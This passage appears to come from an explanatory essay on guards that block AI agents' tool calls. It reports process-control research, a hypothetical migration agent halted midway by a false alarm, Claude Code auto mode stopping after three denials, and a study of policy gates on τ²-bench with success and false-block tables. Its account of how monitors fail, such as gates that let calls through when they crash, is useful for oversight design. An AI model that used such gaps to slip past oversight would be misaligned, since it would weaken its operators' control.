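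Blocking an action is not necessarily safe. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) requires that an automatic response to an attack not drive the plant into an unsafe state. This must hold for false alarms too, since they trigger the same response.

The paper's test case is a simulated chemical reactor that normally runs at a pressure of 2,700 kilopascals and becomes unsafe above 3,000. A purge valve releases vapour to keep the pressure down. When the researchers made the pressure sensor report its lowest value, the controller turned the valve down, and the real pressure passed 3,000 after about 20 hours. A guard that wrongly blocked the controller's commands to open the valve could cause the same rise in pressure without an attacker.

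Holding everything still was safe in another test. Cárdenas and colleagues cut off sensor readings for 20 hours in each of 20 runs, and the pressure never exceeded 2,900. But the reactor had been running steadily, so the old readings remained roughly right. Holding still would be riskier during a start-up, when a valve setting that suits one minute may be wrong for the next. Twenty hours also gives operators time to notice a problem and act, which they wouldn't have on a power grid.

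Software is also risky to freeze in the middle of a change. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's 100,000 customer records to a new database:

1. It pauses new orders so that no record changes during the move.
2. It copies the records.
3. It switches the shop to the new database.
4. It turns orders back on.

After 60,000 records, the guard wrongly flags the copying as a data leak and ends the run. The old database still has every record, but the new one is incomplete and the shop can't take orders. Blocking the first step would only have delayed the move. The same false alarm at step 2 would leave the shop closed until someone noticed, and at step 4 this would happen even though the move had succeeded.

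Auto mode could produce this outcome. When Claude Code runs without a user present, there is nobody to ask after three denials in a row, so Anthropic has the software terminate the process. That is reasonable when an agent keeps attempting something dangerous, but three related false alarms in a row would have the same effect on the shop.

One remedy is to check the whole plan before orders stop. Another is to record "orders paused" in the state model and allow the calls that resume orders even after the guard has blocked something else. But a guard that can only block calls can't make the agent finish, as Fred Schneider's analysis of monitors implies. If the run ends early, some other program has to resume orders using the old database, which works here because that database is still complete. If the agent had deleted each old record after copying it, finishing the move might be safer than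 stopping.

### When blocking helps the agent finish

A correct block can also save a task the agent was about to ruin. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this on the airline part of τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the observed failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error, so nothing prompted the agent to correct itself.

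The researchers wrote four *gates*, short programs that read the database before a call and either allow it or reject it with a reason. The gates check whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the allowance, whether a call would change the number of passengers, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it. If a gate crashes, the call goes through, which is the opposite of LeanGuard's rule. This avoids false alarms when a gate crashes, but it also lets harmful calls through.

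GPT-4o-mini attempted each of the 50 tasks five times with and without the gates. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 15 new attempts per task.

| | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Success, first experiment | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Success, repeat | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Success on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| Success on the other 24 tasks | 46.7% | 51.7% |
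| Chance that all five attempts at a task succeed | 8.0% | 26.0% |

Most of the improvement came from tasks where the gates acted, and the change on the other tasks could be chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while no setup without gates did so in more than one attempt in 16. The gate reads the booking from the database, so the customer's story doesn't affect it.

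Reddy and colleagues also compared each block with the correct solution to the task, for the four gates and a fifth that they had considered:

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Effect of removing the gate on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 |

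The baggage gate was almost always wrong, but overall success still rose, so the problem was visible only when the gates were examined separately. The researchers credit nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate. The evidence for this is weak, because removing that gate lowered success by only two points, while the total gain was about 12. Success rose when the passenger gate was removed, even though that gate never made a mistake. This could be chance, but it's also true that correctly blocking an action doesn't complete the task. In one task the agent kept running into the same rejection and failed all five times.

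About 80% of the blocks in the table were correct, a far higher share than in the company with one harmful call in 10,000. The benchmark's tasks tempt agents to break rules, so violations are common. In ordinary traffic, the baggage gate would still make false alarms but would have even fewer violations to catch. The cancellation gate would do much better if its rule is right, because when a check makes no false alarms, all its blocks are correct however rare violations are.

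The gates also raised the success rate of GPT-5.2, a stronger model, from 61.2% to 71.6%. However, the researchers didn't repeat that test, and the gates made results worse on three tasks. The researchers wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so new tasks would probably bring more mistakes. They also didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have helped as much.

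LeanGuard, by contrast, slightly lowered overall success on the same benchmark, mainly because it did worse on the retail tasks. With Reddy and colleagues' gates, success on eight retail tasks went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance. The retail tools already reject many forbidden requests and report an error, so the gates had little left to prevent. A bug in one gate also blocked corrected requests that the tools would have accepted. Reddy and colleagues recommend that companies with control over their own tools either put the rule in the tool or leave out the duplicate gate.
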